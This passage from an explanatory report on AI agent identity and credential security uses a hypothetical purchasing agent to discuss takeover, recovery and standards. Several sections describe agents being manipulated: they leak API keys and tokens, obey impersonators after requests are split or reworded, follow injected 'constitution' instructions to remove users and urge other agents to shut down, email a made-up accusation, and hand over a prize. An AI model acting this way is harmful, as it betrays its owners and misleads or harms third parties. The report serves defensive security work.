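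The attacker asked an agent for its API key and got it. Over three weeks, they used credits worth about $600,000 to run publicly available models. They had also added their own login to the server, so METR had to deal with the server as well as replace the key. This was a crime, and it meets the definition of usurpation because METR was entitled to control the account and the model provider relied on the key when it accepted the requests.

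METR gives three reasons why nobody noticed sooner:

- Its evaluations use models heavily and often produce spurious error messages, so staff were accustomed to both.
- Its usage dashboard didn't show everyone the requests that the provider had turned away for exceeding a limit.
- The provider had given METR the credits for free, so spending had no natural ceiling, and METR had no way to set one for that key.

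METR would have had an early warning from an ordinary bill, but it wasn't paying, so the provider bore the loss in computing capacity. The $600,000 figure is the value of the credits, which may be well above what the provider spent to run the models.

METR believes that the attacker saw no sensitive information. The researcher had no access to unreleased models, and an outside security firm, Calif, validated METR's findings. But the conclusions are METR's own, and METR was the victim and missed the intrusion for weeks.

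In May, other attackers tried to get into METR's systems by testing stolen passwords, requesting OAuth tokens and sending staff deceptive messages. They used agents heavily to look for weaknesses. By then, METR had accidentally exposed a way to query unpublished evaluation data, which an independent researcher reported. The attackers had probed the same service, but METR found no sign that they discovered the flaw or reached private data.

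### Okta's tests of OpenClaw

In *Phishing the agent*, Kirk and Daly (2026) tested how readily agents give away secrets by trying to obtain passwords and tokens from OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs an agent on the user's own computer and takes orders through chat services such as Telegram. They connected OpenClaw to different language models.

| Model | Set-up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| dolphin-mistral:7b, a model that its makers designed to work without the usual restrictions | The agent had to fill in an inquiry form on the mock website of a pie shop | It entered all its stored passwords, keys and tokens in the field for an email address |
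| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The testers asked the agent to act as a helpdesk administrator, on a computer whose user had given standing permission to read some saved passwords | It sent a Wi-Fi password to the "attacker" through Telegram |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The testers assumed that an attacker had already captured the owner's Telegram account | The "attacker" obtained an OAuth token |

In the pie-shop test, nobody asked for the credentials. The agent's system prompt mentioned a credential tool it could use, and the form had a field for an email address. The model had none of the restrictions that would normally discourage such behaviour, so the test is weak evidence about mainstream models.

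The tests with Claude are more informative because the models sometimes resisted. One agent acknowledged that it had live credentials and refused to write code that would have exposed them. In another, an agent sent the token for a test Gmail account when asked. It immediately warned that the token was no longer safe and that the user should cancel it, but such a warning helps only if the owner reads it before the thief does.

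Kirk and Daly don't state how many times they ran each test, so their results show that these failures can happen but not how often, and any comparison between the models would be a guess. All of the tests were demonstrations on the testers' own systems. METR's experience is better evidence that criminals use the same approach, though METR doesn't name the model that revealed its key.

### Taking over the channel instead of the key

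In the test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the testers assumed that an attacker had already broken into the owner's Telegram account, and did not break in themselves. The agent treated messages from that account as the owner's, so the testers, playing the attacker, could give it orders, alter its long-term memory and restart it. When they asked for the token, they agreed with the agent that sending it through the chat would be unsafe. They obtained it by splitting the job into requests that looked less dangerous and by erasing the agent's memory of the earlier steps.

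An intruder of this kind doesn't need the agent's credentials to act in its name. Suppose Orchard's head of purchasing instructs Quill through a chat account on a phone. Someone who takes over that chat account can tell Quill to buy 40,000 jars. Quill's software will sign the order with the right key on the right server, so the supplier's checks will all succeed. Orchard has lost control of Quill's account even though nobody has copied its key.

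Palo Alto Networks' *How Autonomous AI Agents Like Openclaw are Reshaping Enterprise Identity Security* describes a flaw in OpenClaw itself, CVE-2026-25253, that could leak a user's tokens and let a stranger run commands on the computer after one click on a malicious link. MITRE (2026), a non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, investigated OpenClaw in February and warned that attackers could take complete control of an agent by stealing its stored credentials and making it run powerful tools. It considered the misuse of trust, settings and autonomy potentially more dangerous than low-level bugs. Both sources describe possible attacks and don't show that any took place.

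*Agents of Chaos*, the study in which a tester posed as an agent's owner, also describes another way to gain lasting control of an agent. Over two weeks in February 2026, twenty researchers tested OpenClaw agents in a laboratory, giving them real email accounts and a private Discord server. One researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to write a "constitution" with him and keep a link to it in its memory. He could still edit the document, and he later added instructions to it. Ash refused about half the time, but the researcher reworded the instructions until Ash complied. Ash removed people from the Discord server and tried to get other agents to shut down.

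This was prompt injection, because the researcher never had Ash's credentials or its owner's. But he could change Ash's instructions whenever he liked, much as a thief with the owner's login could. He had to reword his requests until they worked, whereas the owner could overrule others with one message. In a separate case, Ash agreed to leave the server after someone pressed it for over an hour, but changed course as soon as the owner told it to stay.

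### When a name or an email address is enough

The tester who called himself "Chris" first tried the trick in a channel where Ash had already refused to give him other users' information and told him to ask Chris, Ash's owner. When he changed his display name there, Ash detected that his user ID was the same as before. The trick later worked in a new private channel, which had no record of that exchange.

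The files he had Ash delete there held its memory, tool settings and description of itself. He also changed its name. Little of the old Ash was left except the running program and its accounts. A researcher later used the same impersonation to announce a made-up emergency, accusing a fictitious person of planning violence. Ash emailed the accusation to its whole contact list, and within minutes people in the laboratory were asking what it meant.

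Several researchers had tried to impersonate Chris before anyone succeeded, and *Agents of Chaos* gives no success rate. Ash used the open model Kimi K2.5, and the researchers had ignored OpenClaw's advice not to let untrusted people write to an agent directly, so the test was a demonstration under permissive conditions. Still, Ash had the information it needed to detect the impersonation, because it had caught the same person in the other channel by checking the permanent user ID. It had no fixed rule requiring it to compare the ID every time.

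One remedy would be to have ordinary code make the decision instead of the language model. A flaw in software from ServiceNow shows that the code must also check the right thing. Large companies use this software for IT support and other internal requests, and outside chatbots and agents can pass messages to the AI agents inside it. For each message, the software has to establish which program sent it and on which user's behalf.

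Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found that ServiceNow had shipped the same secret to every customer for use by outside programs. Anyone who learned it could contact any customer's system where the feature was active. The software then matched the message to a user by email address alone, without a password or a second check, so the sender could impersonate any user whose email address they knew.

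According to AppOmni, these two mistakes would have done limited harm without AI agents, because a stranger could send messages as an employee but couldn't receive the replies. ServiceNow supplied an example agent that could create records anywhere in a customer's system, and Costello demonstrated that a stranger could use it to create a new account with full administrative powers. The agent could complete several steps from one message, so the stranger didn't need to see its replies.

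AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later on the systems it hosts. Customers who ran the software themselves had to install an update. The public record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), appeared on 12 January with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Two days later, the American cybersecurity agency CISA entered "none" under exploitation. A working demonstration existed, but no crime had been reported. However, a stranger who used the flaw would have appeared in a company's records as one of its employees.

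### Lapsed domains and imitated names

With did:web, a stranger who registers orchard.example after it lapses can publish a new DID document for Quill without resetting a password. A software developer's account was taken over in a similar way in May 2022, when someone registered the lapsed domain behind the email address of the person who maintained ctx, a small Python package. This let the domain's new owner receive the developer's email, reset the password and publish a version that collected secrets from computers that ran it. The package site removed that version about ten days later, and a man who claimed responsibility described it as research. No AI agent was involved, but an agent's account is vulnerable to the same attack if its password can be reset by email.

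Attackers can also take over an endpoint while its owner still holds the domain. For about two hours in April 2018, attackers diverted traffic meant for Amazon's DNS servers. They sent MyEtherWallet users to an imitation of the cryptocurrency site and stole roughly $150,000. The imitation had no valid certificate, so browsers displayed a warning, but some visitors ignored it. Software that contacts Quill's endpoint would normally refuse such a connection unless its developer had turned off certificate checking.

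Imitating a name is easier than taking it over, because the impostor doesn't have to take anything from the owner. In September 2025, the security company Koi reported on a package called postmark-mcp, which let agents send email through the service Postmark. Postmark hadn't published the package and never lost control of its own accounts. Early versions worked as promised, but a later one secretly sent the publisher a copy of every email, exposing the messages of agents whose users had trusted the name.

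*Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) describes conditions that make such confusion likely on ClawHub, the official marketplace for OpenClaw add-ons, called skills. ClawHub hosts more than 56,000 skills. Different skills can have the same display name, such as "Skill Vetter", but each also has a unique short name that appears after its publisher's name. An agent that installs a skill by its display name could get a stranger's version. Palo Alto Networks also mentions research that found malicious OpenClaw skills.

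Agent Cards, the files in which agents describe themselves, can mislead other agents without being forged. In April 2025, Tom Neaves of the security company Trustwave demonstrated this on test systems where a language model read agents' cards to decide which agent should get each task. A malicious agent exaggerated its abilities in its card and received tasks that should have gone to other agents, although it didn't take over anyone's name or account. A signature would not have exposed the exaggeration, because it would only have confirmed, correctly, that the card came from the malicious agent's operator.

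### Would a DID have helped?

The table compares the cases in which someone gained control of an account or an agent, or could have done so.

| Case | Link that failed | Who found or stopped it | How long it lasted | Would a DID have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moltbook (exposure) | Access rules on the database | Outside researchers | Under three hours after the report, and an unknown time before | Yes, if agents kept their own private keys |
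| Drift (crime) | Storage of the chatbot's tokens | The chatbot's owner and Salesforce, which cancelled the tokens | About ten days | Only if the thieves couldn't reach or use the private key |
| METR (crime) | The dashboard's login, then the agent | METR's staff | About three weeks | No |
| Okta's Telegram test (demonstration) | The owner's chat account | The testers | One test | Only if the owner had to sign each order |
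| "Chris" in *Agents of Chaos* (demonstration) | The match between a display name and the owner | The testers | A private conversation, with a later repeat | Yes, but so would Discord's user ID |
| ServiceNow (exposure, with a demonstration) | A shared secret and the match by email address | An outside researcher | A week after the report, and an unknown time before | Yes, but so would an ordinary login |
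| ctx (unauthorised takeover) | The domain behind an email address | The package's users and its host | About ten days | Yes with did:key, no with did:web |

Outsiders found the faults at Moltbook and ServiceNow by looking for them. The software architect whom Kirk describes learned of the misuse from a large bill. METR took three weeks to notice misuse because it had no such bill to alert it. These cases are a biased sample because they include only problems that someone noticed. A thief who used Quill's token to place one modest order a month, of the usual size and from a usual supplier, would cause no such alarm and might never appear in a security company's report.

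A DID would have made the most difference at Moltbook. If each agent had logged in by signing a challenge, the site could have stored public keys instead of tokens, and a stranger who copied all 1.5 million keys couldn't have used them to log in as anyone. A site can offer this kind of login without DIDs. But strangers could also write to Moltbook's database, so an intruder could have replaced Quill's public key with their own. To prevent that, the site would have had to fetch each key from the agent's DID document. Intruders could still have edited posts, unless every post carried a signature that readers checked.

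An agent at METR disclosed its API key, which it could read, and an agent that can read a private key can disclose that too. Special hardware can stop anyone from copying a private key, but the attacker had their own login to the server and might have been able to make the hardware sign requests there. In that case, they could have used METR's account until somebody shut the server down.

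## Preventing takeover and regaining control

A credential broker would have kept METR's API key out of the agent's reach. It is a separate program that holds a secret and uses it on the agent's behalf. With a broker, an order from Quill would go through four steps:

1. Quill's language model writes a request, such as "order 2,000 jars for €500". The request contains no credential.
2. The broker, which runs on a different machine or under a different user account, compares the request with Orchard's rules on suppliers, prices and delivery addresses.
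3. If the request complies, the broker attaches the marketplace token and sends the order.
4. The broker removes anything secret from the reply and passes the rest to Quill.

In an article about Okta's tests, SC Media argues that an agent can't reveal a secret it never received. The article reports that in the test with the hijacked Telegram account, the agent eventually revealed the token by posting a screenshot of it. Anyone who relies on telling an agent to keep a secret has to foresee tricks like this.

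Many companies keep passwords in a vault that supplies them to programs on request, but an agent that gets a password this way can still pass it on. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved*, the password-manager company 1Password is building a broker that ties each credential it issues to a particular agent and to the person who authorised it. Those records would help an investigator, but an agent that receives the credential itself could still disclose it.

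A broker also can't check whether Quill has a good reason for a request. If a prompt injection gets Quill to order 40,000 jars, the broker will send the order unless a rule forbids it. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority for someone who has none. Project Navi, a company that sent its design to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposes three compartments: an untrusted agent, a hardened broker, and a privileged runner. The agent's permissions would be leases, and people would give informed consent to what it does.

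For Orchard, the main drawback of a broker would be upkeep. Someone has to write rules for every service Quill uses and update them when the business changes. If the broker fails, every agent that depends on it stops, and an intruder who captures it can use all those agents' credentials.

### Narrow permissions

The marketplace can enforce limits too. An ordinary OAuth token might allow Quill to "place orders". NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post of August 2026, points to an extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which allows much more specific permissions. Quill's token could cover packaging from three named suppliers, up to €5,000 a day, for delivery to Orchard's warehouse. A thief with this token could still order jars, but only for delivery to that warehouse.

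NIST warns that agents may try several routes to a goal and may find forgotten credentials that let them do more than their own permissions allow. Giving Quill a narrow token therefore does little to restrict it if an old, unrestricted API key is still in a settings file on the same server.

Orchard could also require a person to approve each order, but a buyer who approves forty of Quill's routine orders a day will probably approve the next one without reading it. NIST compares this danger to a known attack on logins, in which a thief sends so many approval requests to someone's phone that they eventually press "allow". Approval works better for rare events, such as a first order to a new address.

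### A theft noticed after six hours

Suppose a thief copies one of Quill's credentials at 09:00 and orders €1,000 of jars every ten minutes, starting immediately. Orchard notices at 15:00, and the marketplace cancels the credential at once. The loss depends on which credential the thief copied.

| What the thief copied | How long it works | Fraudulent orders |
|---|---|---|
| A 90-day API key with 80 days left | 6 hours | €36,000 |
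| A new 15-minute access token | 15 minutes | €2,000 |
| The same token and the refresh token that renews it | 6 hours, plus up to 15 minutes | Up to €38,000 |
| Both tokens, when the marketplace limits the account to €5,000 a day | 6 hours, plus up to 15 minutes | €5,000 |

A stolen credential that the thief can't renew works until it expires or someone cancels it, whichever comes first. The API key worked for 6 hours, but it would have worked for 80 days if nobody had noticed. The access token alone works for 15 minutes, whether or not anyone notices.

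A thief who also has the refresh token can exchange it for a new access token every 15 minutes, so about two dozen exchanges cover the six hours. The theft then lasts for *D* plus the time left on the last access token. Many services keep accepting that token until it expires, even if it has been cancelled, because they check only its signature, expiry date and permissions. But they look up an API key in a database on every request, so cancelling a key takes effect immediately. In this case the short-lived token is slightly worse than the 90-day key. The marketplace could remove this extra time by checking every access token against a list of cancelled ones, though this adds a lookup to every request.

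Some services make each refresh token work only once and issue a new one with every renewal. If Quill's software and a thief both use the same token, the service detects the second use and cancels the whole series. Since Quill renews every 15 minutes, Orchard might learn of the theft by 09:30. But Orchard would get no warning if the thief had stopped Quill's software or if Quill was idle for the weekend. False alarms also occur when the reply containing a new token gets lost and the program retries with the old one.

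A thief with the marketplace's signing key wouldn't need Quill's tokens, because the key would let the thief issue new ones, with any expiry date, for any account that accepts tokens signed with it. NIST's *Protecting Tokens and Assertions* (2025), a draft for federal agencies and their cloud providers, describes foreign attackers who stole a provider's commercial signing key. Because of a checking error, government systems accepted tokens signed with that key, and the attackers took more than 60,000 emails from one agency.

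The draft recommends using a signing key for at most 30 days if a cloud provider's customers share it, three months if each customer has its own, and a year for a system on an agency's premises. Even 30 days is far longer than the six hours in the example, so the draft also requires hardware protection that makes the key harder to copy, except for low-risk systems.

### Tokens tied to a key

Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), an OAuth extension, ties a token to a private key in four steps:

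1. Quill's software generates a pair of keys.
2. It requests a token and signs the request with the private key. The marketplace puts a hash of the public key, called a fingerprint, in the token.
3. With each order, the software sends the token and a newly signed proof. The proof covers the web address, the time and a hash of the token.
4. The marketplace checks the proof as well as the token.

The test for bearer tokens given earlier, accept(*t*, *action*), gains three conditions:

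accept(*t*, *action*) ∧ hash(*key*) = fingerprint(*t*) ∧ Verify(*key*, *proof*, *s*) ∧ *proof* is fresh

A stranger who finds the token in a log file can't produce the proof. If the marketplace also ties the refresh token to the key, the thief in the example can't use either of the copied tokens.

Mutual TLS does the same job with certificates. When Quill's software connects, it presents its own certificate and proves that it has the matching private key. The token contains a hash of that certificate. The software doesn't have to sign each order separately, but Orchard has to issue and renew the certificates. If a hosting company decrypts the marketplace's traffic, it has to pass the certificate's details on to the marketplace.

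NIST says DPoP can reduce the danger of token theft in many cases. It doesn't help if Quill's software keeps the private key in an ordinary file beside the token, because a thief will copy both. Keeping the key in special hardware prevents copying, but an intruder on the server could still use the hardware to sign proofs and save them for later. A service can make saved proofs useless by requiring each proof to include a random number it has just issued. The intruder then can't use Quill's token once Orchard shuts them out of the server.

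### Committing to the next key

A thief can do more harm with a key that authorises changes to Quill's DID document. Orchard and the thief are then in a race, because whoever replaces the key first can shut the other out. Pre-rotation prevents the thief from winning that race with the current key alone. It uses a hash function *H*:

1. Orchard generates two pairs of keys. It publishes the first public key, *K*₁, together with *h*₂ = *H*(*K*₂), the hash of the second public key. It stores the second private key offline, for instance on a device in a safe.
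2. Orchard uses the first private key for everyday signing.
3. To replace *K*₁, Orchard takes the second private key out of the safe and generates a third pair. It publishes *K*₂ and *h*₃ = *H*(*K*₃) and signs this entry with the second private key.
4. A supplier's software accepts the change only if the hash of *K*₂ equals the published *h*₂ and the signature matches *K*₂.

A thief with the first private key can sign messages until Orchard replaces it. But the thief can't choose the replacement key, because any key they generate will have the wrong hash.

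The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *The did:webvh DID Method* offers optional pre-rotation for the keys that authorise changes to a DID document. The method extends did:web with a history that anyone can verify, and the DID contains a value computed from the start of that history. So if orchard.example lapsed, a stranger who registered it could take Quill's file offline but couldn't start a new history under the same DID. Orchard can also choose to have outside witnesses approve each change before publication, though they could delay Orchard in an emergency.

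Pre-rotation depends on how Orchard stores the second private key. If it is on the same server as the first, a thief can take both, replace the keys and lock Orchard out. If Orchard loses the second key, it can still sign with the first key but can never replace that key.

### Ranked keys and a 72-hour window

Under did:plc, the method Bluesky developed, a controller can undo some takeovers. According to PLC Directory's *did:plc Method Specification* (2025), each DID has one to five rotation keys, listed in order of authority. Anyone holding one of these keys can change the DID's details, including the list of keys. For 72 hours after a change, anyone holding a key higher in the list than the one used can cancel it.

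Suppose Quill has a did:plc identifier with two rotation keys. The higher one is in Orchard's safe and the lower one is on a server. At 09:00 on Monday, a thief copies the lower key and uses it to replace both keys with their own. Orchard notices at 15:00 and takes these steps:

1. It finds the last entry in the DID's public log from before the theft.
2. It writes a new entry that follows directly from that one, with a fresh lower key in place of the stolen one.
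3. It signs the new entry with the key from the safe and sends it to the directory.

The directory accepts the entry if it arrives within 72 hours of the change it cancels and was signed by a key that ranked above the thief's. This works even though the thief removed Orchard's key from the list, because the new entry starts from the state before the removal. The thief's entry stays in the log but no longer counts. The same procedure can undo a permanent deactivation.

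Orchard has until 09:00 on Thursday, which is plenty of time after a six-hour delay. If the thief acts at 17:00 on the Friday before a bank holiday, the deadline passes at 17:00 on Monday, while the office is closed. METR took about three weeks to notice that its account was being misused, and a did:plc takeover would have become permanent long before then. The window therefore most helps people whose software watches the log and alerts them to any unexpected change.

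If the thief takes the key from the safe, Orchard has no higher key to respond with. Buying a DID carries a similar risk. If Orchard sold Quill's DID and transferred it with the lower key, Orchard could use the higher key to take it back within three days.

Orchard also has to trust the directory, which the company behind Bluesky runs. The directory could refuse Orchard's entry or show suppliers the wrong branch of the history. It also records the times it uses to judge whether the 72 hours have passed. The specification mentions moving control of the directory to other organisations, and possibly letting users choose the length of the window.

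Many Bluesky users don't hold a rotation key, because their hosting service holds one for them. AT Protocol's official guide, *Account Recovery*, says that most people with a reputable host don't need their own key, and that anyone who loses theirs can no longer use it to recover the account. The host can restore an owner's access by email, but a thief who has taken over that email can use the same process to get into the account.

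### Repairing the damage

Cancelling the credential is only the first part of a repair. After the theft at 09:00, Orchard would need to do the following, roughly in this order:

1. **Stop new access.** Orchard cancels refresh tokens first, so that the thief can't obtain more access tokens, and then cancels those that still work. It also ends open sessions.
2. **Save the evidence.** It copies the server's logs and memory before wiping anything.
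3. **Look for other ways in.** The intruders in two of the earlier cases had created a new login or service account, which would have survived the cancellation of the stolen credential. Orchard should also check recovery email addresses and connected apps.
4. **Create new keys on a clean machine.** If Orchard generates them on the infected server, the thief may copy them too.
5. **Withdraw the old keys.** NIST's draft on tokens advises removing them from the published list and requires the destruction of every copy, including backups. It adds that attempts to use a retired key can reveal continuing misuse.
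6. **Restore Quill's memory and instructions** from a copy that predates the theft, in case the thief edited them.

Orchard has to warn suppliers as soon as it cancels the credential. It shouldn't sign the warning with the stolen key, because the thief could use that key to send a false warning that names a different replacement. Orchard could phone them, or sign with a company key that it stores elsewhere. The warning should identify the old key, say when someone else may have used it, and explain how to confirm open orders.

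Replacing credentials can cause problems. In 1Password's survey, described below, a network administrator recalled a major outage that happened because an agent was using an expired credential. The company took a long time to find the cause because it had almost no records of what its automated accounts did. Large companies also have many credentials to replace. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in companies, which found 144 for every human identity. The non-human identities include those of ordinary software.

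### Which signatures to trust

Orchard may know when it noticed the theft but not when the theft happened. Suppose its engineers last inspected the server at 02:00 and can show that nobody else had the key then. If the marketplace cancelled the key at 15:00, any signature made in those thirteen hours could be Quill's or the thief's.

To know when a message was signed, a supplier needs a time recorded by someone other than the signer, such as the marketplace or a timestamping service. A thief with the key can write any date in a message and sign it.

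| Order signed with the old key | What the supplier should do |
|---|---|
| The marketplace recorded it at 01:00 | Treat the signature as sound |
| The marketplace recorded it at 05:00 | Ask Orchard to confirm it |
| It is dated 01:00 but first appeared at 16:00 | Reject it and ask for a new signature |

Choosing a time earlier than 02:00 would mean more phone calls about genuine orders, while a later one might lead suppliers to accept forged orders. Orchard also has a reason to disown a genuine order from 05:00 if the price of jars has since fallen. A log kept by the broker would help by recording whether Quill had requested the order. Orchard could send the marketplace a hash of the log every hour to show that it hadn't altered the log afterwards.

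If the thief had taken Orchard's own signing key, Orchard would also have to review every credential it had issued since 02:00, because one of them might authorise a program the thief controls.

### Every way back is another way in

Orchard can regain access to a lost account through a recovery email address, a helpdesk or a key kept in a safe. Anyone who gains control of one of these can also get in. An attacker took over the ctx developer's account this way, through an old email domain. Adding more recovery methods therefore makes permanent loss less likely but theft more likely.

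To illustrate the size of the effect with invented numbers, suppose that each person who holds a key has a 2% chance per year of having it stolen and a 5% chance of losing it, and that these events are independent. Orchard could give copies of one key to three people, or it could use threshold signing, which splits a key into shares so that a set number of people have to cooperate to sign.

| Arrangement | Chance that thieves can sign | Chance that Orchard can't sign |
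|---|---|---|
| One person holds the key | 2% | 5% |
| Three people, any one of whom can sign | 5.9% | 0.01% |
| Three people, any two of whom can sign | 0.12% | 0.7% |
| Three people, all of whom must sign | 0.001% | 14% |

Requiring two people out of three is better on both counts than relying on one person. Saucier lists threshold control among the forms of custody that suit software agents. The figures are too optimistic if all three people keep their shares on the same kind of laptop, because one malicious program could steal all three shares. Orchard would also have to reach two people at 15:00 before it could act.

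### Credentials that only the agent holds

Others may also distrust the owner. If Orchard can log in as Quill, a supplier can't be sure that a promise came from Quill and not from an Orchard employee. One solution is to give the credentials only to the agent.

In October 2024, developers from Nous Research and from Teleport, a project associated with the blockchain company Flashbots, tried this with an agent called TEE_HEE on the social network X. Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* explains how they ran the agent's code in protected hardware and transferred the account to it:

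1. The developers gave the program the password to an email account. It checked that the account had no recovery options and changed the password to one that it generated itself.
2. It logged in to the agent's X account, changed that password too, and linked the account to the email address.
3. It removed any phone number and connected apps and ended all other sessions, so that none of these could let the developers back in.
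4. The processor then signed an attestation report, which included the account's name. Anyone could compare the report with the published code.

The agent posted every 30 minutes. If the hardware and the code worked as intended, no developer could post in its name. The program would release the passwords to the developers after seven days, so the report was good evidence of exclusive control for only one week.

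During that week, the arrangement would have shut out honest developers too. If the agent had posted a libel, they couldn't have logged in to delete it. They could have switched off the machine, but the post would have stayed online, and they might have lost the passwords for good if the machine had the only copy. X could still suspend the account, because the developers had sealed only the login. The language model also ran elsewhere, through a service called OpenRouter, which the developers explicitly trusted. Someone there could have changed what the agent said without knowing its password.

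A public game the following month showed a different weakness. An agent called Freysa held a cryptocurrency prize under instructions never to release it, and players paid to send it messages. The 482nd attempt won about $47,000 by persuading the agent to hand it over, without stealing a key. When an agent has sole control of an asset, anyone who can persuade the agent can take the asset, and no owner can intervene.

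An owner who could stop an agent but not speak for it would avoid part of this dilemma. The marketplace could issue Orchard's security manager a credential that freezes account 48213 but can't place orders. A thief who stole the credential could interrupt Quill's business but couldn't buy jars, and a supplier could still be confident that Orchard's manager hadn't written Quill's messages. Somebody must be able to lift the freeze, and that power needs protection too. A frozen agent also can't repair itself, so a faulty Quill would stay frozen until someone with authority to change its software fixed it.

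### Standards and practice in late 2026

Many of the tools described here are ready to use. DPoP, mutual TLS and Rich Authorization Requests are finished Internet standards, though none was designed specifically for AI agents. Standards for agents are much less advanced.

In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026), NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) asked the public basic questions, including how to issue, update and revoke agents' keys, and whether to tie an agent's identity to particular hardware. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, an Identiverse conference session listing.

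*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on 27 October, sets out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles call for each agent to have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and for access to be minimal, temporary and revocable. An agent should not be able to alter the record of its actions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle. It plans to publish a practice guide with worked examples, based on laboratory demonstrations.

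That guide is some way off. In mid-November, NCCoE was still using its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, to request comments that would help it prepare a draft project description. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term a September executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.

The most comprehensive IETF proposal that Otsuka and colleagues reviewed in April was a draft called AIMS. It covers an agent from registration to retirement, but its security sections were unfinished, and it was an individual submission that the IETF had not adopted. In its August post, NIST also mentions emerging work on Transaction Tokens, which would carry the details of a permission along a chain of agents so that each step can narrow it. The FIDO Alliance, which sets standards for logging in without passwords, is in the early stages of designing authenticators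 for agents.

The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains OpenID Connect, told NIST in March that people expect identity systems to provide detailed control over agents, though these systems are still maturing. It suggested, among other ideas, letting an agent act explicitly on a user's behalf and ask the user for consent on a separate device. Otsuka and colleagues object that people can't answer such requests as fast as agents can make them, and NIST has the same worry about constant approvals.

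Companies aren't yet using the available tools consistently. 1Password, which sells credential-management software, surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large American firms in May and June 2026. Help Net Security reports that 40% of the developers gave agents access that continued after the task ended, and about a quarter wrote credentials directly into scripts or settings files. Among developers who used agents, 33% said their company had suffered a breach or security incident involving automated accounts with too many permissions. That figure covers more than AI agents, and 1Password benefits from alarming answers. But leaving access open and writing credentials into files both make repair slow. If an engineer has pasted Quill's API key into a dozen scripts, Orchard will have to find and update them all before its purchasing works again.
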